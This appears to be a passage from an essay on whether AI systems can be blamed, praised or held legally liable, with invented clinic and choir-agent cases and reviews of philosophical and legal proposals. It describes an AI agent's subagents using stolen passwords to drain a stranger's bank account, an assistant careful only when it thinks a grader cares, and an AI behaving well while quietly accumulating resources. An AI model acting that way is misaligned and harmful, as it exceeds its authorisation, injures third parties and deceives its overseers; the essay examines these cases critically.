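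It is unclear whether punishing a company makes people less eager to punish its machine. Meier and colleagues' third study suggests that it might, since blame for one party reduced blame for the other. But in Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, participants blamed the user less when the developer was negligent, and blamed the AI almost as much as before. Participants in both studies read about invented harms to other people, so the results don't show how victims would respond.

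No survey of this kind can show that a machine deserves punishment. When McCloskey's sheriff frames an innocent man, the crowd's anger is real, but it is not evidence that the man is guilty. Philosophers need arguments about what machines are like, whether they are defending blame for machines or claiming that machines cannot be punished because they cannot suffer. If people blame a robot because they think it knew what it was doing, we should find out whether it did.

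The wish to punish still gives institutions a reason to act, because victims who feel that nobody took the harm seriously have a legitimate complaint. Ungless and colleagues argue that punishing an AI could express condemnation and give victims some emotional release, even if it did nothing else. But a court can condemn what happened without pretending that the machine is guilty. It can also order an investigation, make the company pay, and punish any human who was at fault. Engineers can show the victims what they changed to prevent the same harm.

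Deleting the system in public would be cheaper for the company than most of these measures, so there is reason to be suspicious if the company proposes it. It could also mislead people about the system's abilities. Ungless and colleagues report the concern that people will think of AI as more human than it is if the state holds it accountable. They add that harsh treatment of a humanlike machine might encourage cruelty towards people, even if the machine felt nothing.

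Researchers could learn more by studying people whom an AI system has actually harmed, such as customers who lost money because a chatbot misinformed them. All of them could receive an explanation and compensation, and some could also learn that the company had paid a fine or deleted the chatbot. If learning of the deletion did not make people more satisfied, there would be little reason to offer it as a punishment.

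## The proposal to praise and blame AI systems

Surveys can show that people blame machines, but not whether that blame makes sense. Suppose a clinic lets patients ask an AI assistant about their medicines. A woman with kidney disease asks what to take for back pain, and the assistant recommends ibuprofen, which can damage weak kidneys. The assistant didn't open her file, which contained her diagnosis. She spends a week in hospital.

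A nurse tells the assistant what happened and that it should have checked. It replies that she is right and that it answered too quickly, then adds a rule to the notes it reads before every conversation. From then on, it opens the file first. An engineer who replaces a faulty part gets a similar result, but doesn't criticize the part. Some philosophers think that criticism like the nurse's can be real blame.

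### Resentment and management

Most proposals to praise and blame AI systems start from P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, which distinguishes two attitudes. We take the participant attitude towards people we have a relationship with, such as friends or colleagues, and we can feel resentment and gratitude towards them. We take the objective attitude towards someone we see as a problem "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". We may fear or pity such a person, but we don't resent them, and we talk to them mainly for the effect it will have.

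Strawson also distinguished two reasons not to resent someone. If a colleague trod on your hand because someone pushed him, he has an excuse. You stop resenting what he did, but you go on treating him as a colleague. Other people are exempt because of who or how they are. Open University teaching material gives a child and an addict as examples. The objective attitude is appropriate towards them. Strawson thought that we can also adopt it for a while towards ordinary adults, perhaps for relief from a difficult relationship, but that we could hardly live that way all the time.

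Changing a system so that it does no more harm belongs to the objective attitude. The other half of repair, making good the damage, can belong to either the objective or the participant attitude. If a friend breaks your window and pays for it because he feels he owes it to you, he is acting as a participant. If his insurer pays, the window still gets replaced, but nobody has made amends.

One way to tell which attitude the nurse took is to ask whether another method with the same result would have satisfied her. If she could have typed the new rule into the assistant's notes herself and would have been just as happy to do so, she was managing the assistant, however reproachful she sounded. She would probably feel differently about a doctor who had given the same advice. She would want him to understand why checking files mattered, so a pill that made him do it would not be enough.

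### Tigard's separate senses of responsibility

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) tries to extend Strawson's approach to machines. He uses David Shoemaker's division of responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability. According to Gogoshin's summary in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (2021), Tigard argues that a machine can be responsible in one of these senses without meeting the conditions for the other two.

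The advice might be attributable to the assistant. A single rushed answer could be a fluke, but if the assistant regularly replied without opening files, it would be careless in much the same sense as a doctor who did that.

It also seems to be answerable, since it explained itself. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising another paper, reports the objection that a machine asked why it did something can at best give the causal history of its act. "I answered too quickly" is a causal history, and it may not be true. The nurse could also ask the assistant to defend its advice. If it said that it recommends ibuprofen only where the relief outweighs the risk, she could check this by changing the kidney results in a test file and seeing whether the advice changed. People also invent reasons for what they have done, as Gogoshin points out, so it would be unfair to demand perfect self-knowledge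 from a machine. Of the three senses, answerability looks the most promising for systems that can discuss their decisions.

Accountability is harder to establish. Tigard considers sanctions that a machine would learn from, but he admits that this departs from the fuller responsibility we ascribe to humans. He adds that such sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than we are. In his notes, he mentions that we fine companies even though they can't respond as a person would. But a fine takes away money the company was trying to keep, whereas the assistant learned from the nurse's criticism and lost nothing.

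Tigard concludes that there is no responsibility gap. The patient may disagree, because a machine that is answerable for its advice still leaves a gap in accountability. If she wants someone to face consequences for what happened to her, an explanation from the assistant won't give her that.

### What blame is for

In *The point of blaming AI systems*, Hannah Altehenger and Leonhard Menges (2024) argue that we have a reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They start from the premise that blaming people does several valuable things. If blame would still do enough of these things when aimed at a new kind of target, they argue, we have a reason to blame that target too, and they think this is true of AI systems. Their argument is about systems with something like beliefs and goals, and they assume that many existing systems are of this kind.

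They set retribution aside because they see nothing good in harming the guilty and doubt that blame could harm a machine. The table shows how the other functions they discuss apply to the clinic.

| What blame can do | How it might work in the clinic | What it needs from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Change behaviour | The assistant adopts a new rule | The ability to learn from criticism |
| Start a conversation about what was wrong | Staff discuss whether fast answers are worth the risk | Nothing, if staff talk among themselves |
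| Protest | The patient puts on record that this should not have happened to her | Nothing |
| Signal values | The nurse shows that she cares about safety and is on the patient's side | Nothing |
| Manage a relationship | The clinic stops relying on the assistant for kidney patients | The ability to make decisions and usually meet a standard |

Blame could change a machine's behaviour if a supervisor reviewed the complaints against it and reprogrammed it, or if the machine learned from a database of blame. Altehenger and Menges think that machines might respond to blame better than people do, since a well-programmed one would not blame someone else in return, or give in to temptation after learning its lesson. But it would also have to recognise bad criticism. If an assistant changed its conduct after every complaint, angry patients could get it to recommend antibiotics they didn't need.

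They point out that conversation and protest don't require the wrongdoer to take part. We discuss the wrongs of American slaveholders, who are dead, and we protest against dictators who will never hear of the protest. Similarly, diners who saw a robot waiter serve white customers first could object out loud to support the other customers, even if the robot understood nothing.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because protest rejects the contempt that slaveholders and dictators showed for their victims. If the assistant had no attitude to the patient, her protest makes more sense as a complaint against those who let it advise her. Also, if a function of blame requires nothing of its target, almost any target will do. The nurse could show that she cares about safety by cursing a staircase on which a patient had slipped. Altehenger and Menges exclude staircases by limiting their argument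 to systems with goals, but protest and signalling, as they describe them, don't require the target to have goals.

Goals do matter for managing relationships. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Altehenger and Menges say that we blame someone, in one sense, when we recognize that they have fallen short of what a relationship requires and change our attitude to them. They imagine an AI system that replaces the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Its owners train it to prioritize the staff plan above everything else. After serving well for a long time, it starts to prioritize searching the internet for bargains instead, and quarrels and unnecessary dismissals follow. The owners stop relying on it and order a new one.

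The clinic would also stop relying on a blood-pressure monitor that gave false readings, and nobody would call that blame. If the two cases differ, it must be because the artificial butler has priorities and the monitor doesn't.

Altehenger and Menges don't claim to have shown that AI systems are blameworthy. They argue that this matters less than usual, because blaming the innocent is objectionable mainly when it hurts them unfairly, and blame doesn't hurt a machine. But a response can be unwarranted without being unfair to anyone, like amusement at a joke that isn't funny.

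### Could the assistant lack good will?

That comparison comes from Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), who argue in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* that blaming a machine can be fitting as well as useful. They are concerned only with attributability. The blame they have in mind is thinking badly of an agent and disapproving of what it did, without anger or any suggestion that it deserves punishment.

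In their main example, a taxi driver called Travis cares only about profit. Driving down a narrow lane at night, he finds a man lying in the road. Stopping or turning round would take time, and nobody is watching, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi with the same goal, does the same thing in the same situation. They ask why Tesber isn't ruthless if Travis is.

Their argument has four premises:

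1. An agent is blameworthy if its act is explained by its lacking a desire for something right or good.
2. AI systems can have desires.
3. Tesber has no desire to avoid killing people.
4. The lack of that desire explains why it ran the man over.

The first premise comes from the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. The desires in question are for things wanted for their own sake. To support the second premise, Altehenger and colleagues consider four theories of desire. According to the simplest, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and Tesber is disposed in this way towards profit. Only the theory that ties desire to feelings poses a serious problem for their argument, and they say that even this theory does not rule out desires in machines.

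The fourth premise needs care, because an absence doesn't always explain what happened. A lack of rain can explain why a crop failed. The fact that aliens didn't bring eternal life to Earth can't, although the crop would have survived if they had. The difference is that the rain could easily have come. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber could easily have had a desire to avoid killing, since its designers could have given it one, so the missing desire is like the missing rain.

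On this account, the assistant's blameworthiness depends on why it did not open the file. If its makers trained it to finish conversations quickly and it did not aim to keep patients well, it resembles Tesber. If it did have that aim but failed to recognise that the file mattered, it made an honest mistake. How it corrects itself is some evidence of which is true. An assistant that aimed to keep patients well should start checking for allergies and pregnancy too, whereas one that aimed only to avoid criticism might check just for kidney disease.

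Altehenger and colleagues use the comparison with rain to explain why toddlers and dogs are not blameworthy, because biology prevents them from acquiring such sophisticated desires. The awkward consequence is that Tesber is blameworthy and a dog isn't partly because an engineer could easily have made Tesber better, which sounds like a reason to blame the engineer. Altehenger and colleagues accept that the designers may be blameworthy as well. They also reply to Hakli and Mäkelä's objection that engineers gave the machine its character, arguing that Travis would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so. This is a good reply if blaming an agent only means describing accurately what it is like. But that kind of blame gives the injured patient very little, because she could accept the description and still have nobody to demand anything from.

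### Good conduct without good motives

In her 2021 paper, Gogoshin argues that motives matter less to praise and blame than we suppose. Following Strawson, she takes responsible agents to be those who are fitting targets of praise and blame. She then argues that praise and blame judge and shape behaviour, since we can't see anyone's motives. She concludes that anything able to reliably behave according to society's moral rules is morally responsible, and that this would include a robot if engineers can build one that does so.

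She gives the example of a man who has promised to help a friend move but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. Breaking the promise was wrong whether or not the friend resents it. The friend's resentment gives the man an additional reason to keep his promises, because being resented is unpleasant. Praise and blame therefore require him to be sensitive to other people's approval, not to the moral reason itself. A machine doesn't need to find resentment unpleasant so long as it responds to correction in some other way.

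On this view, the assistant would be responsible if it generally behaved dependably. But Gogoshin also holds that adults who consistently break moral rules lack the capacity that makes people responsible. Neither an assistant that harmed patients every day nor a lifelong swindler would then be responsible, which seems backwards.

Her second premise is also doubtful. People do withdraw blame when they learn that someone trod on their hand by accident, even though the behaviour was the same. Motives are hard to see, but doctors can't see most diseases either, and they still treat the disease rather than the cough. Researchers can sometimes test for motives in machines directly, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. A clinic would want to know if its AI assistant was careful only when it thought a grader cared, even if the assistant's record so far was perfect.

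Gogoshin concedes that blaming a robot would leave a "blame vacuum", because a robot cannot feel guilt and nobody can truly forgive it. She answers that the same is true of many people, such as some who struggle with addiction or mental illness. For both, she proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that would look after the people wronged and make amends on behalf of wrongdoers who cannot.

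Gogoshin (2024) develops this idea in a later paper, *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*. She assumes that AI systems can't be morally responsible and argues that we lose little as a result. She says the main aims of praise and blame are to get people to behave well and to repair the harm they do, but blame often fails at both. She cites the philosopher Bruce Waller's account of Toyota, which used to fire workers for mistakes on the assembly line. Workers therefore hid small faults until they became big ones. The company then began to treat reports of problems as valuable and to look for causes in the system, and its cars became known for their quality. Air traffic controllers also made far fewer errors after a similar change.

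Under this approach, the nurse at the clinic could report the harmful advice without fear, even if she was supposed to supervise the assistant. Investigators might discover that the company had rewarded fast replies in training. The company could then change the training, the clinic could test the assistant on other dangerous combinations, and the patient could receive compensation, without anyone deciding who was to blame.

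Two success stories are weak evidence, and Toyota changed other things besides its attitude to blame. Its workers also gained nothing from faulty cars, whereas a company may profit from releasing an assistant too early. Gogoshin's answer is to require everyone with a legitimate stake to approve the system before its release, knowing what it can do and how often it goes wrong. Patients who had agreed to a known error rate might accept mistakes as they accept the side effects of a drug. But if the company had concealed the error rate, their agreement would mean nothing, and leaving blame out of the inquiry would benefit the company.

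### Letting the makers off

Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson would not hold the assistant responsible at all. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025), they suppose that a moral agent is whatever we should hold to account, and that the purpose of doing so is to maintain or improve society. Accountability works only with beings who can discuss their duties with us and who respond reliably to rewards and penalties. Adult humans meet both conditions, but we can't negotiate with animals, and a machine's response to penalties lasts only until somebody changes it.

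Schmitz and Bryson argue that if engineers can make a system respond to incentives, they can remove the response just as easily, and so can an operator or a hacker. Deleting the assistant's memory of the nurse's criticism would be much easier than removing a doctor's fear of losing her licence. They don't object to monitoring, disconnecting or deleting software, as Floridi and Sanders propose, because these measures help humans to control it. But they see little value in describing this as holding the software responsible, and compare it to swatting a fly.

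They also warn of "ethics sinks", their name for responsibility gaps that go unnoticed because people have assigned the responsibility to something that can't bear it. Suppose the clinic writes to the patient that the assistant has acknowledged its mistake, apologised and changed its procedure. The letter is true, but it leaves out that the company trained the assistant to answer quickly and that the clinic never tested it on people with kidney disease. An assistant that apologises well makes such letters more convincing, and the apology costs the company almost nothing. The philosopher Jan Wasserziehr shares this fear, and argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that the more we humanise these systems, the easier it becomes for their creators to avoid responsibility.

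Schmitz and Bryson say organisations should keep clear lines of human accountability and use AI only where staff can check its work. For example, a pharmacist can tell whether a painkiller suits a patient without knowing how an AI assistant chose it. But putting a person in charge isn't enough. Schmitz and Bryson repeat M. C. Elish's warning about "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for systems they had no real power to control. A nurse who had to approve hundreds of messages an hour would be in that position.

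Altehenger and Menges agree that the worry that blaming machines hides the real culprits is valid, and they offer three answers. First, their argument gives only one reason for blaming a machine, and the danger of distracting people from the company may outweigh it. Second, in some cases no human is to blame, so there is no culprit to hide. Third, the real culprit is sometimes absent when the victim needs support, and people can then show solidarity only by responding to the machine.

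The first answer is fair but is a large concession, because the danger is greatest where companies have the most to hide. The second works only after an investigation, since nobody can know beforehand that no human was at fault. People can say more without blaming the assistant than the third answer implies. The nurse can sincerely tell the patient that she should never have received that advice.

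Several parties can be at fault for the same harm, so blaming the assistant need not reduce anyone else's share of the blame. Some surveys have found that it can do so in practice. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) examines how mock jurors reassign fault once they can no longer assign any to the AI.

Tesber could be ruthless even if saying so did society no good, so Schmitz and Bryson's argument doesn't refute the claim that Tesber is ruthless. The argument is much stronger as advice to institutions. One could try to answer their objection by building an assistant whose response to criticism nobody could switch off, but somebody would have to guarantee that the safeguard kept working, and the clinic would then need to hold that person accountable.

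### Thanks and credit

Suppose that a month later the assistant notices that another patient's two prescriptions are dangerous together, and warns him. He thanks it.

Strawson holds that gratitude responds to good will, so we are glad, but not exactly grateful, when someone helps us by accident. Altehenger and colleagues apply their account to praise in the same way. If a healthcare robot relieves suffering because it desires to do so for its own sake, it shows good will, and approval of it is fitting. By that standard, the patient's praise is fitting if the assistant warned him because it aims to keep patients well. If it warned him only because warnings earn high ratings, his praise may still be useful, but he is crediting the assistant with a concern it doesn't have.

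It may be easier to deserve praise than blame. Gogoshin cites Susan Wolf's view that a person incapable of cruelty still deserves praise for acting well, even though she could not have done otherwise. If that is right, we can't rule out praising the assistant just because engineers made it helpful. But gratitude usually involves wanting to do something for the person who helped us, as well as approving of what they did, and it is hard to see what would count as returning the assistant's favour.

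Thanking a machine can be worthwhile even if the machine deserves nothing. Tigard mentions "Pretty Please", a feature of Google's voice assistant meant to encourage users to be polite. Thanks can also serve as feedback, but training a medical assistant on them would be risky because patients may be most grateful for the answers they hoped to hear. The woman with back pain, for example, might well have thanked the assistant for recommending ibuprofen. Praise has mixed effects on people too. Gogoshin cites research suggesting that it can weaken moral motivation, and other work in which specific praise made people more interested in an activity for its own sake.

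Approving of the assistant also doesn't settle who should get credit for the warning. The assistant learned from the nurse's complaint to open files, engineers gave it the ability to learn, and pharmacologists discovered that the two drugs are dangerous together. Gogoshin suggests that shared credit may be more practical than individual credit where people and AI systems work together.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports a stricter argument about written work: authorship requires accountability, and language models can have neither. If an AI assistant drafts a leaflet about painkillers, the pharmacist who signs it can answer complaints and withdraw it if it is wrong. That is a good reason to put her name on it, but not to admire her for writing it, just as an editor doesn't deserve praise for a novelist's sentences. Readers can still admire the leaflet, as chess players admire a computer's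 move, without finding a person who deserves all the credit.

The company will probably want credit for the warning, since it built and trained the assistant. That is reasonable, but the same work also gave it a part in the advice about ibuprofen. The company could fairly add that the clinic shares responsibility for both the warning and the advice, since the clinic chose the assistant and decided what patients could ask it.

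## Proposals to make the AI itself liable in law

A clinic and the makers of its AI assistant can argue about blame indefinitely, but a lawsuit needs a defendant. Some legal scholars think the defendant should sometimes be the AI.

An invented case makes it easier to compare their proposals. Tom, the secretary of an amateur choir, asks an AI agent to clean up old concert recordings and gives it a card with $200 on it to rent computing power. After the money runs out, the agent starts several subagents, which are further runs of AI models, to do parts of the job. One finds a list of stolen passwords online. Another uses one of them to log in to the bank account of Ruth, a retired teacher with no connection to the choir, and spends her entire savings of $9,000 on more computing power. The recordings are cleaned up well, and all the subagents have stopped running by the time Ruth notices the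 loss.

Ruth's bank may have to refund her if she reports the theft quickly, but then the bank has lost $9,000 and will want to recover it from someone. For simplicity, suppose the loss stays with Ruth.

### Hallevy's three models

The Israeli legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argued in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) that existing criminal law can deal with AI. He described three models of liability, which prosecutors could use separately or together.

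| Model | Who is guilty | What the prosecutor has to show | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetration through another | The person who used the AI as a tool | That this person intended the crime | Nobody, because neither Tom nor the developer intended a theft |
| Natural and probable consequence | The programmer or user | That this person should have foreseen the crime | Perhaps the developer, if its agents had stolen before when they ran short of money |
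| Direct liability | The AI | That the AI did the act and had the state of mind that the offence requires | The agent, and possibly one of the humans too |

The first model treats an AI as the law treats a small child whom an adult sends into a shop to steal. The second covers people who were careless but intended no crime. It also covers people who intended a different crime, such as a robber who planned only to rob a bank but whose machine killed a clerk.

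Direct liability is the controversial one, because the AI would need a guilty state of mind. Hallevy uses minimal definitions of knowledge and intention. An AI knows something if it takes in the facts and processes them, and it intends something if it has that aim and acts on it. By these definitions, the agent knew that the account belonged to someone else and intended to spend the money. Its harmless goal is no defence, since a man who stole from Ruth to restore old recordings would also be a thief. Hallevy would exempt AI from offences that require a feeling such as hatred, but few offences do. He also suggests that a program with a virus might have a defence similar to intoxication.

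Hallevy also adapts criminal sentences to AI, replacing the death penalty with deletion and community service with work for the public good. Ungless and colleagues quote his remark that models of liability already exist as ways to impose punishment, and the question he asks next, "What else is needed?" They also cite Charney and Solaiman, who think he has not worked the sentences out properly.

Ruth's case suggests that the critics are right. The subagent that took her money has already stopped running, so deleting it would change nothing. Shutting down the AI model behind it might cut off millions of people who had no part in the theft. Convicting the AI also wouldn't return her $9,000.

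### Abbott and Sarch's smaller changes

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch examine the case for punishing AI in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They first set aside crimes that result from some human's wrongdoing, because prosecutors can charge the human. They call the remaining cases hard AI crimes, the term that Nerantzi and Sartor later used for their share-trading program. Ruth's case is a hard AI crime only if Tom and the developer were both reasonably careful.

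Abbott and Sarch take the arguments for punishing an AI seriously. Convicting it could deter developers and owners, who would lose a valuable system, and could express condemnation on behalf of victims. They don't think the lack of a guilty mind rules out punishment, because courts already convict companies by attributing their employees' states of mind to them, and some minor offences require no guilty mind.

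Abbott and Sarch conclude, as Ungless and colleagues report, that the drawbacks of "the radical tool of punishing AI" would be too great. The law would probably have to recognise AI systems as persons of some kind, which could encourage claims that they should have rights as well. Abbott and Sarch think lawmakers could get most of the benefits by changing the law for humans. They suggest new offences of negligently designing, testing or operating an AI system, and wider civil liability to compensate victims. They also suggest that each system could have a designated "responsible person", who might face criminal penalties for neglecting statutory duties.

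A statute could, for example, require the developer's responsible person to make sure agents cannot use other people's passwords. If she never had the agents tested for this, a court could convict her of that failure. This is fairer than the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens want a general to sign, because she would answer for her own neglect rather than for whatever the machine did. If she did everything the statute required and the agent still robbed Ruth, nobody would go to prison, and Ruth would have to rely on civil law.

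### Electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider making AI itself liable in civil law. Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might, in the long run, become "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The other options it listed included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register of robots.

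Making the AI itself liable was meant to deal with harms for which the law made nobody pay. *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann, 2021) gives an example from German contract law. An autonomous program that breaks a contract cannot be liable, because it has no legal capacity to act. If the company operating the program can show that the company itself broke no obligation, the other party bears the loss.

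More than 150 experts opposed the proposal in an open letter in 2018, and the Commission never turned it into a bill. In October 2020, Parliament itself declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The European Union instead extended its rules on defective products to software, including AI, in a directive that covers products sold from 9 December 2026. Those rules do not completely close the gap that had made electronic persons attractive. They cover injuries, damaged property and lost data but not a purely financial loss, so they would not help Ruth. The Commission had also proposed a directive to make it easier for victims of AI to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

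Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against making AI a legal person in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017). They accept that lawmakers can make almost anything a legal person, since legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties that the law can grant in whole or in part. But they conclude that granting it to AI would do people more harm than good. People could transfer their risky activities to an electronic person and leave it to face the lawsuits. The victims would then find the usual ways of holding someone to account, "from apology to jail time", useless or unsatisfying.

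Something similar has happened with other kinds of legal person. In 1985, the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that tried to keep the price of tin stable, ran out of money owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The governments could easily have paid, but Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the council was a separate legal person, so its creditors could not sue the members. The governments later paid part of the debt in a settlement. If the choir's agent were an electronic person, the developer could likewise tell Ruth to sue the agent, which has no money on its card.

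Waltermann considers this objection a misconception, because the law can hold both the AI and a human liable for the same harm. She also rejects the argument that an AI cannot be liable because it lacks consciousness or free will. She says that law is a human construction, so the legal definition of an agent need not match anyone's idea of a "real" one. She is right that holding the agent liable need not excuse the developer, just as holding a careless delivery driver liable does not excuse his employer. But if the developer already has to pay Ruth in full, Ruth gains nothing from being able to sue an agent with no money. Making the agent an electronic person would help her only if someone had to fund or insure it.

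### Which AI is the defendant?

"The agent" may be more than one thing. Several subagents handled Ruth's money, and they may have run on different companies' models. *How to Count AIs*, by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, opens with a similar case. A man lets his AI assistant improve his internet connection. It starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can tell how many there were or which of them chose it.

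The article distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification links an AI's action to a human, so that Ruth can find Tom or the developer. "Thick" identification picks out the AI agent itself, so that a court can penalize whatever made the decision.

Thick identification is much harder. A court could choose the instance, the single run that spent the money, but that run is over. It could choose the model, but other runs of the same model may have quite different goals. It could choose the whole group of subagents, but one of them may only have been asked to find a cheaper supplier. According to the article, the right defendant is the group that shares a coherent set of goals, because otherwise the penalty will miss whoever pursued the harmful goal. But those goals are hard to establish, and a long-running agent may replace its model, instructions and memory one after another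 until nothing of the original is left.

The article uses a comparison to Walmart to argue against avoiding the problem by suing only humans. If a Walmart employee goes on a murderous rampage that no manager could have predicted, it would be odd if the law could act only against the company. The employee knows his own plans and can prevent the killings by not committing them. The owners of AI agents will similarly often be unable to foresee or supervise what their agents do. The evidence is mixed on whether a legal penalty would actually influence the agents.

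### A company run by AIs

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose to leave most of the sorting to the AIs. They would create a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to identify themselves in a public register.

An AI manager would control the company with a private key, a secret number that lets it sign instructions in a way that others can check but not forge. It could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as letting one read files and another spend up to $100. Before accepting a payment, a seller's software would check the signature and the spending limit against the register, much as a shop's card reader checks a credit card.

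Everything signed with an A-corp's credentials would legally be the company's act. An ordinary company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside their job, but an A-corp could not, because its AIs would have no legal identity apart from it.

This would give the manager a reason to be careful. If it gave broad permissions to an AI with different goals, that AI could spend the company's money on something else or commit a wrong that the company had to pay for. An A-corp that kept making such mistakes would run out of money and then be unable to buy the computing power its AIs need to run. The A-corps that survived would tend to be those whose AIs worked towards compatible goals. The law could then treat the company as the agent without settling how many AIs were inside it.

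Suppose Tom had run the choir's agent through an A-corp and put $2,000 into it. Ruth sues the company and wins, but receives only:

$9,000 − $7,000 = $2,000

She is still $7,000 short because the article would give owners limited liability. Tom could normally lose only what he had invested. The article argues that making Tom pay would not deter anything if he could not have prevented the theft, and that people will be more willing to register their agents if their own savings are safe. A court could still make him pay the rest if he had told the agent to steal, mixed the company's money with his own or given the company too little money for the risks it was taking. The article also acknowledges that experience might show that owners should bear more liability.

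This arrangement is better than a bare electronic person, because the owner is on record and the company may have some money. But it partly confirms Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's fear, since proving that $2,000 was too little might cost Ruth more than the missing $7,000. Businesses can look up an A-corp's assets and refuse to deal with it if the assets are too small, but Ruth never chose to deal with it. The article proposes eventually making registration compulsory for agents acting in public, partly because markets cannot protect strangers. Registration alone doesn't put money in the company, though, so compulsory insurance, as for cars, would do more for Ruth.

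The records also have a gap, because the signatures are best at identifying agents that behave openly, and an AI that steals has no reason to use its signature. The subagent logged in to Ruth's bank with her password, so the login looked like hers. Investigators might still find the A-corp by following the money, because the computing power had to go to somebody's account.

On the wider worry about dishonest AIs, the article argues that they would seek resources anyway, and that courts can at least see and confiscate what a company owns. But an AI might still behave well for years while it accumulated enough resources to do serious harm. The companies would make it easier for the AI to accumulate them, although the accumulation would also be easier to see.

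According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, US Senator Mark Warner wants a version of the register, a federal registry of trusted AI agents. He also wants the agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. The registry might help Ruth find Tom, but the fiduciary duty would not help her, because the agent would owe it to Tom.

### Pomeranians and wolves

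Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center base their model on medieval English law on animals. Their "canine agentic framework", described in Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is accountable for them.

| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
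| Low risk | "Pomeranian": the owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims | "Fox": people mostly tolerate it |
| High risk | "Pit bull": the owner is liable and faces closer regulation | "Wolf": medieval communities hunted the real ones down |

In this analogy, the Pomeranian is MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 to advise businesses. It told them that they could take a share of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers, but the city would be responsible for putting them right. Self-driving cars and systems that prioritise emergency patients are pit bulls. An open model that thousands of developers have copied and altered is a fox, although someone who deliberately released a malicious one could still be liable.

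The choir's agent would probably count as a pit bull, since it can spend money and get into bank accounts. Ruth would therefore seek compensation from Tom or the developer. The agent itself never pays, so the framework is closer to ordinary liability for owners than to Hallevy's direct liability. Its main contribution is to match regulation to the danger, so the city's chatbot would not face the controls that an agent with access to money needs.

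The categories are less clear when an owner loses control. Farrar presents the attack on Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, because the agents surprised their creators. But the agents were soon known to be OpenAI's, and California sued the company. They were more like pit bulls that had got loose. If losing control of a system made it a wolf, the most careless owners would escape liability.

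### The law that keeps liability on people

At least one company has tried something like the defence that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to refund him because its policy did not allow claims after travel. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

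In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The ruling is a useful warning to companies, but small-claims tribunals do not set binding precedents. Moffatt's position was also stronger than Ruth's, because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website to speak to customers, whereas nobody had authorised the choir's agent to enter Ruth's account.

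A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to claims by strangers as well as customers. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. In California, therefore, the developer could not defend itself against Ruth's claim by arguing that the agent had acted by itself, but she would still have to prove that the developer had been careless or find another legal basis for her claim.

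Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have also ruled out legal personhood for AI, in laws that deny it to animals and features of the natural environment too. Courts in those states could not make an AI an electronic person. An A-corp might still be allowed, because the legal person would be a company with human owners. *How to Count AIs* notes that Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by a "consensus algorithm". Opponents could reply that a company run entirely by AIs in effect gives them personhood, so a legislature that wanted A-corps would be wise to permit them explicitly in the statute.

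Members of Congress have proposed making it easier to sue the humans. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. Hawley compared them to a defective toy car that injures a child. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes the CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would help third parties bring lawsuits against developers of AI, which brings it closer to Ruth's case.

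The proposal most directly about agents is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as imposing criminal and civil liability for hacking. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) gives the main terms in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could prosecute both, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

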